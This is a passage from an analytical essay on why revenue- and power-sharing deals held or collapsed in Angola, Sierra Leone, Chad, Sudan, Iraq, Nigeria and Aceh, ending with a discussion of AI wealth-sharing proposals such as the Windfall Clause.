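Angola's government had tried a similar bargain five years earlier. The National Union for the Total Independence of Angola (UNITA), a rebel movement under Jonas Savimbi, had fought the government since independence in 1975. It agreed to elections in 1992, rejected the result and went back to war. By late 1994 UNITA was losing ground and wanted a ceasefire, though Savimbi sent a subordinate to sign the peace agreement. The government was winning and signed only under intense diplomatic pressure, according to Human Rights Watch's *The Lusaka Peace Process*.

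The *Lusaka Protocol* (1994) gave UNITA 167 posts, from four ministers down to 75 administrators of communes, the smallest units of local government. The posts included the minister of geology and mines and the governor of Lunda Sul, a diamond province. UNITA did not get the governorship of neighbouring Lunda Norte. The river diamond deposits in that province's Cuango valley are among the richest in the world, according to the Institute for Security Studies.

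The mines minister had limited power. Under the *Lusaka Protocol*, UNITA's ministers had to follow the government's programme and could not commit the state's money without approval from the cabinet or the prime minister. The government later also discussed letting a UNITA company mine legally, but no lasting arrangement came of it. In the meantime UNITA kept most of its mines. Global Witness' *A Rough Trade* (1998) estimates its income from them:

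| Year | UNITA's diamond income (millions of dollars) | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 600 | War resumed late in the year |
| 1993 | 600 | War |
| 1994 | 600 | War until the November agreement |
| 1995 | 320 | Ceasefire, with local fighting |
| 1996 | 700 | Ceasefire, with local fighting |
| 1997 | 700 | UNITA joined the government in April |
| 1998 | 200 | War resumed in December |

These are rough estimates of a secret trade, but they suggest that UNITA earned slightly more than half of its $3.72 billion after signing the peace agreement. Savimbi told a French newspaper in 1996 that UNITA was keeping the diamond areas to survive. This was a commitment problem. Giving up the mines would have weakened UNITA much as giving up its guns would have, and it would then have had to trust a government whose army chief had publicly called the agreement a military mistake.

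Both sides kept buying weapons. In June 1997 the government captured 10 to 15 percent of UNITA's diamond areas, and by January 1998 it had established its administration in Cuango. These losses probably explain part of the fall in UNITA's income in 1998. Sanctions may explain some of the rest, but the UN didn't begin targeting the group's diamonds and bank accounts until July 1998.

The new rule banned Angolan diamonds that lacked a government certificate of origin (Misser 1999, *How Unita Beats UN Gems Embargo*). Global Witness found that enforcement was weak. Traders could claim that the banned stones came from neighbouring countries, whose exports faced no effective checks.

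UNITA still refused to hand over its strongholds of Andulo and Bailundo, and that September the government suspended UNITA's ministers. Accounts differ on who restarted the war in December 1998. According to an analysis on ReliefWeb, Savimbi abandoned the peace process, while Human Rights Watch reports that the government attacked first, with air raids on Bailundo. Both can be true, since UNITA had broken its promise to give up the territory and the government then tried to take it by force.

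UNITA won some early battles but could not match the government's income for long. The government had oil, and Human Rights Watch reports that it bought weapons with some of the $870 million that companies paid for three exploration blocks. UN investigators also began publicly naming the people and governments who helped UNITA evade sanctions. Le Billon writes that UNITA lost logistical and diplomatic support in 2000 and 2001 as a result. Government troops killed Savimbi in February 2002, and UNITA's remaining commanders agreed to a ceasefire in April.

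That ceasefire revived the Lusaka agreement, and the *Diamond Industry Annual Review Angola 2005* (2005) reports that the agreements made under it still stood three years later. UNITA had accepted terms under which Savimbi was never willing to give up his territory. By then it had lost the mines, the war and Savimbi, so it is hard to say which loss mattered most in its decision to accept.

### Did these deals only reward violence?

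Denis Tull and Andreas Mehler, whose 2005 article Binningsbø and Dupuy discuss, argue that power-sharing in Africa rewards violence and encourages other groups to take up arms. Lomé is an obvious example, because it gave a man appealing against a death sentence the status of vice president. Kabbah also made the head of another armed faction, the Armed Forces Revolutionary Council (AFRC), chairman of a peace commission, although the agreement had not promised him the post.

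Liberia offers stronger evidence. Dupuy and Detzel (2008), in *Appeasing the Warlords*, conclude that successive agreements there, by giving faction leaders more and more power, effectively encouraged the factions to keep fighting over territory and resources.

Angola fits the argument less well. Global Policy Forum quotes UN sanctions monitors who concluded that Savimbi used the peace process to recover from the defeats of 1994 and rearm. But UNITA did not enter the unity government until April 1997, and most of its money came from mines it already held, so the ceasefire helped it far more than the government posts did. Angola is therefore weak evidence against giving rebels such posts, though it is a reason to worry about a long ceasefire that leaves them in control of their mines.

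Binningsbø and Dupuy argue that Lomé helped Kabbah's government defeat the RUF. The deal brought Sankoh to Freetown, against the wishes of many of his followers, which made him easy to arrest. It also put Kabbah in charge of handing out the posts and provided for the peacekeepers who protected his government.

They also argue that the deal split the rebels. In October 1999 the RUF drove its AFRC allies out of the town of Makeni. Sam Bockarie, one of Sankoh's top commanders, refused to disarm and fled to Liberia that December, fearing that Sankoh would have him killed. Many ordinary fighters saw little benefit from a deal that gave their leaders houses and titles in the capital.

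The evidence that the rebels split is good, but whether Lomé caused the split, or the split ended the war, is less clear. The RUF and the AFRC had been drifting apart since the attack on Freetown in January 1999, six months before the agreement. The RUF still held nearly all the diamond areas months after Sankoh's arrest, and Binningsbø and Dupuy themselves list Guinea's attacks, British help and sanctions among the reasons the RUF gave up. They can't say whether Kabbah planned to trap the rebels or was just lucky.

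Bangura (2001), in *Strategic policy failure and governance in Sierra Leone*, counted Lomé among the country's failed peace accords, a reasonable judgement before the war had ended. With hindsight, the agreement probably gave the government time when its Nigerian protectors were about to leave, though without foreign troops that time might have helped the RUF just as much.

The trap also works only if the leader accepts the offer. Savimbi turned down a vice-presidency in 1996 and stayed in Bailundo with his army. He had reason to be afraid, since government forces and their supporters had killed several senior UNITA figures in Luanda, the capital, in 1992. In 1998 the government backed a breakaway UNITA faction in Luanda, but most of the movement's members of parliament refused to join it, and the split did nothing to stop Savimbi's troops.

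Binningsbø and Dupuy ask why rebels would sign power-sharing deals if governments use them to defeat their enemies. Kabbah's success may have helped to end the war in Sierra Leone while giving rebel leaders elsewhere another reason to stay out of the capital and keep their mines.

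## Chad: an oil revenue law guaranteed by the World Bank

Chad passed a law dividing its oil revenue in January 1999, more than four years before any oil flowed. In Sierra Leone and Angola, by contrast, the rebels were already mining diamonds when their governments offered them posts. Chad's law was a condition of development finance, and the World Bank acted as an outside guarantor. Because the law was not a peace settlement and no rebels signed it, the case provides little evidence about whether sharing money ends wars. It tests whether an account abroad and a powerful guarantor can make a government keep a promise about revenue once the money arrives.

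### Why Chad accepted the terms

In 2000 Chad had about 8.5 million people and an average income of around a dollar a day. It is landlocked, so its oil could reach the sea only through a pipeline of more than 1,000 kilometres across Cameroon. A consortium of oil companies led by Exxon was willing to build one, but the companies and their banks insisted that an international development agency take part.

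This gave the World Bank far more influence than its money alone would have. The Bank and its affiliates put in about 338 million dollars, or 9 percent of the estimated cost, according to *The World Bank Group Program of Support for the Chad-Cameroon Petroleum Development* (2009), an assessment by the Bank's Independent Evaluation Group. In return, Chad had to accept rules for spending its oil revenue. The Inspection Panel, which hears complaints about Bank projects, describes these rules as a requirement of the pipeline project. Bank staff and consultants largely designed them, though Chadian officials reviewed them and parliament passed them into law.

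### Who got 100 dollars of royalties

The law covered "direct" revenue, meaning the royalties and dividends that the state received from three oilfields. The companies paid this money into an escrow account in London, where a third party held it and released it only on agreed conditions. Repayments on Chad's loans for the pipeline came out first.

Ten percent of what remained went into a Future Generations Fund, which would invest it abroad for when the oil ran out. The other 90 percent went to special accounts in Chad, and the government had to spend most of it on "priority sectors" such as health, education, roads and farming. The table shows how 100 dollars of royalties, after loan repayments, was split before and after Chad changed the law in January 2006.

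| Use of the money | 1999 law (dollars) | 2006 amendment (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Future Generations Fund | 10.00 | 0 |
| Priority sectors | 72.00 | 65.00, with security now on the list |
| General government budget | 13.50 | 30.00 |
| Oil-producing region | 4.50 | 5.00 |

Dividends followed nearly the same rule, except that the producing region got no share of them. The 13.50 dollars for the general budget was temporary, and from 2008 it was supposed to go to the priority sectors too.

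A nine-member oversight board, the Collège de Contrôle, had to approve spending from the special accounts. Five members came from state institutions: the supreme court, the two houses of parliament, the treasury and the regional central bank. The other four represented non-governmental organisations, trade unions, human rights groups and religious communities. The Republic of Chad's *Decree Number 240/PR/MEF/03* (2003) let the board refuse a payment and inspect projects on site. But if the board did not answer within five working days, the payment counted as approved. The supreme court settled any dispute.

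The law left out several kinds of oil income. Income taxes on the oil companies and customs duties went straight into the ordinary budget, as did revenue from any field beyond the first three. The law also did not cover signing bonuses, such as the 25 million dollars the consortium paid Chad in 2000, a large part of which the government spent on military equipment. And the law divided only Chad's share of the earnings, which the Bretton Woods Project's *Chad Cameroon oil and poverty reduction don't mix* (2003) put at 22 percent of the expected profits, compared with 71 percent for the companies.

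### How the arrangement collapsed

Oil began to flow in October 2003, about a year early. That year war broke out in Darfur, across the border in Sudan, and refugees and armed groups moved into Chad. In 2005 President Idriss Déby removed the constitutional limit on his terms, which gave his opponents another reason to take up arms. Early in 2005 the government also began asking the Bank to loosen the law, but the Bank urged it to give the rules more time.

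On 18 December 2005, rebels based in Sudan attacked the border town of Adré. Eleven days later, parliament amended the law. The amending law, the Republic of Chad's *Loi n°002/PR/06* (2006), abolished the Future Generations Fund, which held 36 million dollars, and more than doubled the share for the general budget. It also made security a priority sector and let ministers change the list of priorities by decree. Under the new percentages, the government could have put up to 95% of royalties towards security. But the amendment closed one gap by extending the law to all of Chad's oilfields.

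The Bank responded within about a week by suspending payments on all its loans to Chad and freezing the government's withdrawals from the London account. Déby already knew about these penalties when he made the change final by signing the amendment on 11 January.

Over the next few months the government got around the freeze. At its request, the oil companies temporarily stopped paying into the account, with a waiver from the Bank. One person told the Independent Evaluation Group that "the revenue lockbox turned out to be made of tissue paper." In April 2006, when crude oil was selling for about 70 dollars a barrel, rebels fought their way into N'Djamena, the capital, and the government threatened to stop oil production unless the Bank released the money. The freeze made this threat more believable, because Chad had less to lose from stopping production if it could not spend the proceeds.

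The two sides reached an interim deal that month and a fuller one in July. The Bank accepted the end of the savings fund and lifted the freeze. In exchange, Chad promised to spend 70 percent of its whole budget on priority sectors, which no longer included security. According to an announcement in the energy law journal OGEL (2006), Chad would also create a stabilisation fund and support the oversight board.

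The new promise was broader than the old one, but Chad did not keep it. Military spending rose sharply in 2007, and only 58 percent of the budget went to the priority sectors. Rebels reached the capital again in February 2008. In August the Bank asked Chad to repay its loans for the oil programme early, and on 5 September the government repaid all 65.7 million dollars. The Bank then left Chad's oil sector. Oil prices had reached a record two months earlier, and the repayment equalled about 13 days of Chad's 2008 oil revenue.

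### A guarantor with little left to withhold

The Bank's strongest threat had been to stay out of the pipeline project, and it lost that threat once the companies had built the pipeline. It could still withhold loans, but high oil prices made them much less important to the government.

The original forecasts assumed a price of about 15 dollars a barrel and direct revenue of about 250 million dollars for 2005–08, or 62 million a year. The law reserved 82 percent of royalties for the savings fund and the priority sectors, so breaking it would have freed at most about 51 million a year. If the Bank could have withheld 100 million a year in aid, the government would have done better to obey. But Chad received about 300 million dollars in 2005, so breaking the law could free as much as 246 million, and the threat of losing 100 million in aid would no longer have been enough.

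By 2008 Chad's oil income had reached about 1.8 billion dollars, although the country was producing a quarter less oil than in 2005. Most of the increase came from higher oil prices. The companies had also begun paying income tax in 2006, eight years earlier than forecast, and the 1999 law had never restricted the use of that money.

The rebellion gave the president even more to lose. A president who expects rebels in the capital may think he will lose his office or his life if he underspends on the army, and no loan is worth that risk to him. The Bank was also in a weak position to keep up the pressure, because the account it froze held the money for schools and clinics. *Chad and World Bank* (2006), a statement from Publish What You Pay, a coalition that campaigns for openness about oil and mining revenue, urged both sides to return to talks.

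The escrow account addressed the commitment problem by keeping oil revenue out of the government's reach, but this worked only as long as the companies kept paying into it. They had wells and a pipeline worth billions of dollars that they could not move, and Chad's government could do them much more harm than the Bank could. The account would have been stronger if the companies had faced a serious penalty for paying anywhere else and the Bank had been unable or unwilling to waive that penalty.

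### Why savings rules need political backing

In *The Political Economy of Natural Resource Funds*, Humphreys and Sandbu explain why even a government that cares about the future may raid a savings fund. In their model, a ruler has a sum of money to spend over two periods and may lose power before the second. A rival who takes over will spend what is left mostly on a different group, so the ruler prefers to spend more now.

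If a ruler has a one-in-three chance of losing office and gets no benefit from what a rival would spend, ten dollars saved is worth only about $6.70 to the ruler, before any interest. A legal limit on spending does not change this calculation unless breaking it would hurt the ruler. Both sides could gain if each promised to treat the other's supporters fairly when in power, but neither has much reason to believe such a promise. Déby kept power until he died in 2021, but in 2006 he had good reason to doubt that he would still be in office to spend the fund.

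Humphreys and Sandbu also compared yearly changes in oil earnings and government consumption in 91 countries. Where parliaments and coalition partners placed few checks on rulers, a doubling of oil earnings was associated with a rise of about 9 percent in government consumption. A government that funded a fifth of its consumption from oil would therefore spend almost half of the extra money within a year. Oil earnings and government consumption had little connection where the checks were strong.

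This result does not test savings funds directly, and countries with strong checks may differ in other ways, such as easier borrowing when oil prices fall. But Humphreys and Sandbu also cite a 2003 study by Davis and colleagues, which found that countries with funds already tended to have steadier spending before they set them up. Funds seem to work mainly in countries that would have managed their money fairly well without them.

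Chad's oversight board was short of skilled staff, and it received the companies' reports through the government it was meant to check. Ministries often ignored its requests for information. In 2008 the government replaced every member except the chairman without consulting the groups the members were supposed to represent.

Humphreys and Sandbu suggest that countries with weak institutions could rely on stronger ones abroad. They propose an international clearing house that would hold a country's oil money, delay any change to the rules and freeze the account after a coup. The delay would have been useful in Chad, where parliament abolished the savings fund in a single vote. But a clearing house would face the same difficulty as the London account if a government could persuade the companies to send the money elsewhere.

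### Bad faith or bad design?

The Independent Evaluation Group rates the programme's outcome unsatisfactory and mainly blames the government's lack of commitment. It argues that no other design would have met the Bank's goals without that commitment, and that a committed government would probably have succeeded despite the design's flaws.

In its reply to the evaluation, Chad's government says that attacks by rebels armed by Sudan forced it to invest heavily in defence, and that its budgets had stayed close to the agreed shares until then. The attacks probably explain much of the military spending in 2007, but not the arms the government bought with the bonus in 2000. The government also asked to change the law months before the attack on Adré.

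Others thought the scheme was unsound from the start. Oil Change International's *World Bank Pulls out of Chad Pipeline* points out that local and international groups had warned the Bank about corruption and instability before it backed the project. The Bretton Woods Project complained in 2003 that the project's seven layers of monitoring were either ineffective or unable to bind the Bank or Exxon. That criticism was fair, but better monitoring would not have saved the law, because Chad changed it in public and the Bank knew by mid-2007 that the government was missing the new target. Like the monitors in Aceh, the Bank could not reverse the breaches it identified.

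The critics seem right about the guarantee. A guarantor is needed because a government might break its promise, so the Chadian government's lack of commitment is a weak excuse for the guarantee's failure. The Bank had identified the risk that this commitment would fade once the oil began to flow, and had found no strong safeguard against it.

The design also encouraged waste, because the Bank's targets measured how much Chad spent and not what it got for the money. Primary classrooms built under the scheme cost about twice as much as those paid for from the ordinary state budget. Chad built 14 hospitals and 85 health centres, but most lacked staff, equipment or medicines. The evaluators suggest that a limit on military and other non-priority spending might have worked better, since the Bank could then have focused on the quality of other spending. That might have reduced the waste, but a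 government fighting for survival would probably have broken the limit too.

The Bank's involvement may still have done some good. Priority sectors received 49 percent of the government's own spending from 2004 to 2006 and 58 percent in 2007, and the evaluators think the share would have been lower without the Bank. They also think rising oil prices would have led the companies to build the pipeline anyway, perhaps a year or two later and with weaker protection for the environment and local people. If so, the Bank's refusal to take part would only have delayed the money reaching Déby.

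The producing region's share survived the 2006 amendment. The region was allocated about $110 million from 2005 to 2008, and the committee in charge spent nearly four-fifths of that, much of it on water, electricity, schools and markets. The share may have lasted because it was small and because cutting it would have angered people who lived beside the wells.

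## What separated the deals that held from those that collapsed

Neither a strong guarantor nor a generous offer fully explains why some deals held. The World Bank backed Chad's oil law, but the law lasted only seven years. Aceh's peace agreement had unarmed monitors who left within 16 months, and the war there has not resumed. Aceh's rebels refused 70 percent of the gas revenue in 2001 and accepted it in 2005.

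Whether a deal counts as having held also depends on what one expects it to do. It can get the parties to sign, keep them from fighting each other, or stop other groups from starting a war, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the others. Sierra Leone's rebels signed in 1999 once their leader had his post, but the deal collapsed within a year. Sudan's 2005 agreement kept its two signatories from returning to full war, but war continued in Darfur.

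| Deal | What was shared | Who collected | Who received | Power the weaker side kept | Who could check | Guarantor | Paid? | Fighting afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudan 2005 | Half of net southern oil revenue | Khartoum | Southern government | Own army, independence vote | In practice, only Khartoum | UN peacekeepers, with little power | Mostly, with arrears | No full war between signatories; war in Darfur |
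| Sudan and South Sudan 2012 | Pipeline fees and compensation | South Sudan, from oil sales | Sudan | Control of the wells | Both, with independent meter tests | African Union mediators, UN threat of sanctions | Yes, on easier terms from 2016 | No new war between them; civil war in each |
| Iraq 2005 | Share of the federal budget | Baghdad | Kurdish government | Own army, and for a time own exports | Each side disputes the other's figures | None | On and off | One round, in October 2017 |
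| Nigeria 2000 | 13 percent of revenue from local oil | Federal government | State governments | Constitutional minimum | States, poorly | Constitution and courts | Mostly, some of it years late | Insurgency grew |
| Nigeria 2009 | Stipends, training, contracts | Federal government | Militants and commanders | Most of their guns | Each recipient | None | Yes, until cuts in 2015–16 | Attacks fell, then returned in 2016 |
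| Aceh 2001 | 70 percent of oil and gas revenue | Jakarta | Rebels' local opponents | Rebels still armed | Jakarta | None | Yes | War got worse |
| Aceh 2005 | 70 percent, later also a national grant | Jakarta | Province, soon under ex-rebels | Elected office | Outside auditors, on paper | Monitors until 2006 | Yes | No return to war |
| Angola 1994 | 167 government posts | UNITA, at its own mines | UNITA leaders | Army and mines | Nobody, for smuggled stones | UN, with late sanctions | Posts filled in 1997, suspended in 1998 | War resumed in 1998 |
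| Sierra Leone 1999 | Minerals commission and ministries | RUF, at its own mines | RUF leaders | Army and mines | Nobody, for smuggled stones | West African and UN troops | Posts given, lost in 2000 | Collapsed in 2000 |
| Chad 1999 | Oil money, divided by use | Account in London | Ministries, savings fund, oil region | No rebel party to the law | Oversight board, World Bank | World Bank | Until 2006, then on new terms | Rebels attacked the capital twice |

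### Keeping the means to do harm

Jack Paine, a political scientist, traces some rebellions in oil regions to the commitment problem. If he is right, a group that keeps its weapons should be able to make the government keep its promises. This fits well with southern Sudan, which got most of its money, and with the Niger Delta militants, who recovered much of theirs after the attacks of 2016. It fits less well with the Kurds, because Baghdad stopped paying them in 2014 even though they had an army.

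Aceh is a clear exception, since its rebels gave up their guns and the peace lasted. The RUF and UNITA are also exceptions, since both stayed heavily armed and their deals collapsed.

Armed force seems to support a deal when it lets the weaker side cut off the resource income, as in southern Sudan, but not when it lets that side live off the resource, as the RUF and UNITA did. The Kurds moved from being able to cut off the income towards living off the oil themselves when their pipeline to Turkey opened, and three years later they voted for independence. The delta's commanders don't fit this pattern neatly, because they could sell stolen oil and still accepted the amnesty. But the government tolerated much of the theft, so they did not have to choose between the oil and the amnesty.

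Violence may also win money for fighters but not for their region. Archibong (2022) used Nigerian public finance data from 1988 to 2016 and found that protests increased federal transfers to the protesting regions, but only if those regions were politically aligned with the government. Other kinds of conflict had no such effect. The delta's militants got stipends and contracts, while the oil states' share stayed at 13 percent.

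### Checking the sums

Being unable to verify payments explains disputes better than it explains wars. Southern Sudan's leaders could not check Khartoum's figures, and in 2007 they left the cabinet for two months, but they did not go back to war. For 15 years Nigeria's oil states did not receive all the money they were owed, but they did not take up arms. The arrangement in Chad collapsed even though the World Bank could see that the government was breaking its promise.

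The 2012 pipeline agreement between Sudan and South Sudan is better evidence that monitoring helps a deal hold. It put South Sudan's staff at the meters in Sudan, and the two countries have not fought over oil since exports restarted. But they had also just learned what a shutdown costs, and either that experience or the monitoring could have made them more careful.

Better figures could still remove a source of suspicion. Ross and colleagues suggest that oil companies publish what they pay, and that independent organisations produce their own statistics, which local people may trust more than the government's. In Sudan, a company's figures exposed large gaps, but no one could make Khartoum pay the difference. Bell describes a 2003 agreement in the Comoros that set up a commission to verify the spending of both the central government and the autonomous islands. Checking both sides would also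 suit Iraq, where neither trusts the other's figures.

### Holding an office the other side cannot take back

Six agreements gave rebels or regional leaders some kind of office. In southern Sudan, the Kurdish region and Aceh in 2005, that meant a regional government that the centre could not simply dismiss, and the signatories mostly stayed at peace. In Angola, Sierra Leone and South Sudan's 2018 agreement (which had no revenue formula), it meant jobs that the president could take away, and all three deals collapsed.

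This is the clearest pattern among the cases, but there are only six. With three successes and three failures, a feature that was present in three deals but had no effect would still appear in exactly the three successes one time in 20. Someone who tried five unrelated features of this kind would have about a 23 percent chance of finding at least one such match by luck.

The three successes also involved movements with a home region to govern, while the three failures followed wars for control of the whole country. The RUF had no region that would reliably elect it, and its party won no seats in 2002. These cases cannot show whether secure office kept the peace or whether wars over a region are easier to settle this way.

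Elections may also matter within the region that receives the money. Fetzer and Kyburz (2019), in *Cohesive Institutions and Political Violence*, found a strong link in Nigeria between oil revenue and violence, even far from the oilfields. Political militias did much of the fighting. The link was much weaker in places and periods with elected local governments. Politicians in Rivers State did arm gangs to win the 2003 vote, but Fetzer and Kyburz give some reason to think that an appointed council with oil money is worse than an elected one.

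### Paying the people who might fight

The Niger Delta offers the best comparison. Attacks grew while the 13 percent share went to governors. They fell within months of the amnesty starting to pay militants, though governors still received their share. The army's offensive in May 2009 may also have reduced attacks, but they fell most where commanders had accepted the money.

Aceh fits too, because the same 70 percent share failed when it went to the rebels' opponents. But the 2005 agreement gave the former rebels both elected office and access to money, so we can't tell from Aceh which mattered. Nigeria offers a partial test, because its militants got money without office. The money reduced attacks, but they rose again around the time the government cut the payments. By contrast, nobody rebelled in Aceh when its special fund fell by almost half in 2023. Holding office may make peace less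 dependent on continued payments, although Aceh's former commanders were also older by then and had far fewer weapons.

Paying potential fighters was not enough to keep the peace in South Sudan. The government put rival commanders and their men on the payroll from 2006, but the army still split in 2013. The payments had brought them into the army without settling who would lead the country. A deal also doesn't have to pay everyone, since Aceh's peace survived the complaints of ordinary fighters.

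### Surviving a change in the rent

A fall in revenue did not always end a deal. Southern Sudan's oil income dropped by 63 percent between 2008 and 2009 without a return to war. Sharing revenue by percentage probably helped, since Khartoum lost income at the same time and neither side could blame the other for the price. But the south was also waiting for an independence vote, and the effects of the two cannot be separated. In Iraq, the deal of December 2014 broke down within months as prices fell, because the federal and Kurdish governments both needed more money than the oil brought in.

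Rising revenue looks more dangerous. High oil prices made World Bank loans unimportant to Chad and oil theft more profitable in Nigeria. *Oil Price Shocks and Conflict Escalation* (Andersen, Nordvik and Tesei, 2021) studied 132 countries from 1962 to 2009 and found that oil windfalls escalated conflict in countries with much onshore oil but reduced it where the oil was offshore. The paper attributes the difference to fighting capacity. A government can use offshore income to strengthen its forces, but rebels presumably find it harder to reach.

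The 2012 pipeline agreement is better designed than Chad's law in this respect, because its ultimate penalty is a shutdown, which costs South Sudan more when oil prices are high.

### Leaders, regional governments or households

Paying armed leaders is quick and reaches the people who can restart a war. Bell adds that stipends for demobilised fighters can reduce the need to give their commanders control over parts of the economy. But Nigeria's commanders wanted both, and they got pipeline contracts as well as the stipends.

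Regional governments are the more common recipient, and a transfer to one can backfire. *Sharing oil rents and political violence* (Cordella and Onder, 2016) presents a model in which large transfers can prevent a war but small ones can start it. Suppose the central government holds a rent of 100, and a region needs 10 to raise an army with a 30 percent chance of seizing what the centre has left. With no transfer, the region cannot afford to fight. With a transfer of 15 it can, and rebelling would gain it 0.3 × 85 − 10 = 15.5 on average. With a transfer of 70, only 30 is left to seize, so rebelling would lose it 1 on average and it stays at peace.

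In this example the transfer has to exceed about 67 to be safe, but that figure depends heavily on the assumption that a defeated region keeps its transfer. If a defeated region lost its transfer, it would compare the transfer with 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20 before fighting, and any transfer above 20 would keep the peace. Governments often stop paying regions that rebel, so the dangerous range may be much narrower than the first calculation implies.

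Brookings' *Cash for peace?*, a summary of the research, concludes that governments should not start with small transfers and expand them later. Its best example is Colombia, where a 1991 reform sent more money to local governments, and guerrillas and paramilitaries took some of it to finance their operations. Its other examples are weaker. It says fiscal decentralisation played a key role in Aceh's peace, but Aceh had already been offered the same percentage before the peace. It also suggests that revenue sharing strengthened the Peshmerga, but the Kurds had that army long before they received a share of Iraq's budget. The Inter-American Development Bank notes in its own discussion that the model is deliberately simple and that the strength of a country's institutions probably matters most.

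Paying shared revenue to households makes it harder for regional leaders to fund an army, because they have to tax the money back first. In the example, leaders need 10, so if they could collect only a third of the payments, households would have to receive 30. Cordella and Onder therefore find direct payments the most effective way to prevent conflict.

The drawback is that a government that cannot tax people to pay for an army also cannot tax them to pay for services such as clinics. In the model, transfers to regional governments produce the highest consumption, and Brookings considers them much better at providing public services where local taxation is inefficient. There is also a commitment problem, because only some of the transfers that look best in advance are still in the government's interest later. Some of the transfers that remain in its interest prevent war by strengthening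 a repressive regime.

### The case for paying every household

*Direct distribution of natural resource revenues as a policy for peacebuilding* (Sandbu, 2012) makes the fullest argument for household payments. Cash gives people a benefit from peace before a damaged state can build anything, and it leaves officials with less money to steal or hand out to supporters. Citizens also learn how much the oil is worth, in a sum they can compare with their own income. Sandbu hopes that people in places like the Niger Delta would then ask what their governors do with the money, instead of only demanding a larger share from the centre.

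The state could still pay for services. In one version, it distributes all the revenue and then taxes part of it back. If it paid out $100 and collected $75 in tax, the split would be the same as if it had kept $75 from the start. Sandbu expects people to watch the $75 more closely because they would think of it as their own.

The sums could be large for poor families, but unstable. Southern Sudan's oil revenue in 2008 came to 341 dollars per person. If households had kept a quarter of it, a family of five would have had about 425 dollars that year and less than 160 the next, when oil prices collapsed. A stabilisation fund could smooth these swings, but a government might raid it, as Chad's did with its savings fund.

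Wennmann doubts that such payments are practical after a war, when state institutions are weak and registers of citizens are incomplete. Sandbu answers that officials could mark recipients' fingers with ink, as they do at elections, and register them with portable scanners during the first payment. Criminals might rob people on payday, and officials might invent recipients. Sandbu replies that the alternative is usually a corrupt treasury. This comparison is fair for South Sudan but less so for Aceh, where the provincial government has at least kept working.

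Getting leaders to agree may be harder than delivering the cash. Sandbu suggests that donors could make household payments a condition of aid, fund the first few years themselves and then let oil revenue take over. Chad's experience shows that the last step is risky, because donors lose influence when the oil money arrives. Sandbu expects voters to defend the scheme from then on, and calls Alaska's yearly dividend, which began in 1982, virtually irreversible. But Alaska's governor cut it roughly in half during a budget shortfall in 2016. Gillies, in *The Politics of Direct Distribution in Resource-Rich States*, also warns against taking the political benefits for granted.

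Alaska is rich and peaceful, so its experience is weak evidence about former war zones. Bell reviewed peace agreements from 1990 to 2016 and found none that used resource wealth for cash transfers to the population, so nobody has tested the idea as part of a settlement. Nigeria came close in 2009. Its government considered giving delta residents a 10 percent stake in its oil ventures, and MEND, the main militant group, cautiously welcomed the plan. A 2021 law set up community trusts instead, which Sandbu had feared would recreate corruption at the local level.

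Household payments would be a poor substitute for paying fighters. The amnesty stipend was worth about 5,100 dollars a year per fighter, while sharing out the entire 2006 budget of Rivers State would have given each resident about 250 dollars. Household payments might make recruitment harder, but they would not have persuaded a commander to leave his camp. They make more sense as an addition to a deal with armed leaders.

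### Groups that never signed

Deals often leave other conflicts untouched. Sudan's agreement had detailed rules on oil but only vague ones on land, and Wennmann writes that this left long-standing local disputes unresolved as people moved around after the war. A special deal for one region can also make other regions resentful if they feel they are paying for it. Bell suggests that governments should offer fairer shares before violence becomes entrenched, and points to Macedonia's 2001 Ohrid agreement, which greatly reduced tension with the ethnic Albanian minority. That agreement dealt with equality more than resource revenue, so it supports Bell's suggestion only indirectly.

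A payment to every household does not reward violence, so it gives other groups no reason to take up arms for a share. But cash can attract attacks from outside. *Cash and Conflict* (Premand and Rohner, 2023) studies a programme in Niger that chose villages by public lottery from a pool of nearly 4,000 and paid poor households about $16 a month for two years. During the programme, the chance of a severe conflict event rose by 0.63 percentage points, largely because of foreign armed groups such as Boko Haram. These groups may have wanted to loot the villages or sabotage a popular government scheme. The increase disappeared after the payments ended.

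Results differ in the Philippines, where *Conditional Cash Transfers, Civil Conflict, and Insurgent Influence* found a substantial fall in conflict incidents in the first nine months of a randomised programme that gave cash to families who met certain conditions. Premand and Rohner think that unconditional cash may also work better where the fighters are local, because higher incomes give local people more to lose by joining a rebellion. But neither experiment tests Cordella and Onder's main mechanism, because these anti-poverty programmes did not reduce the oil money that a rebel could win by capturing the state.

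## Promises and proposals to share AI wealth

No peace agreement has paid resource money to every household, but many current plans for sharing AI wealth would do something similar. Some would divide only an AI windfall, meaning extremely large profits or economic gains from advanced AI that go to a few firms or countries. Others would give the public a stake in AI companies now, before anyone knows how profitable those companies will be. As of early December 2026, none of the public schemes described here is law, and the companies' promises are voluntary.

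### The Windfall Clause

The most detailed proposal for a company pledge is from 2020. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, suggested that AI firms sign a contract to donate part of their profits if those profits ever became enormous. The amount would depend on a firm's yearly profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. They offered this scale as an illustration:

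| Profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in that band to donate |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a firm makes a profit of 5 trillion dollars in 2060, when world output is 268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first 268 billion, about 24 billion on the next 2.4 trillion, and 464 billion on the remaining 2.3 trillion. The total is 488 billion dollars, or just under 10 percent of its profit.

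A firm with ordinary success would owe almost nothing. If world output were 120 trillion dollars, roughly today's level, a firm with a profit of 200 billion would owe 0.8 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues use this low cost to argue that the pledge is legal in the United States, where directors must act in their company's interest, since a promise that will probably never cost much is a cheap way to win goodwill. For the same reason, signing would be little evidence of how generous a firm would be with a real windfall.

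The small payments in the 1 percent band also have a legal purpose. A firm that had already been paying for years would find it harder to argue in court that it never meant to be bound. The firm's contract would be with a separate body that received the money and passed it on. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open who would run this body, and whether it should pay every country equally, pay by population or favour poorer countries.

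Governments could tax the profits instead. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that taxes mainly benefit the citizens of the country that collects them, while people who lose their jobs to AI may live elsewhere. That is a good reason to look beyond national taxes, but their proposal would leave a private body deciding how to spend hundreds of billions of dollars.

No major AI developer is known to have signed such a clause. OpenAI once had a related rule that capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in. If an investor's 10 million dollars had grown into 5 billion, the investor would have kept 1 billion and OpenAI's nonprofit parent would have received the rest. OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in October 2025, and the nonprofit received about 26 percent of the company instead.

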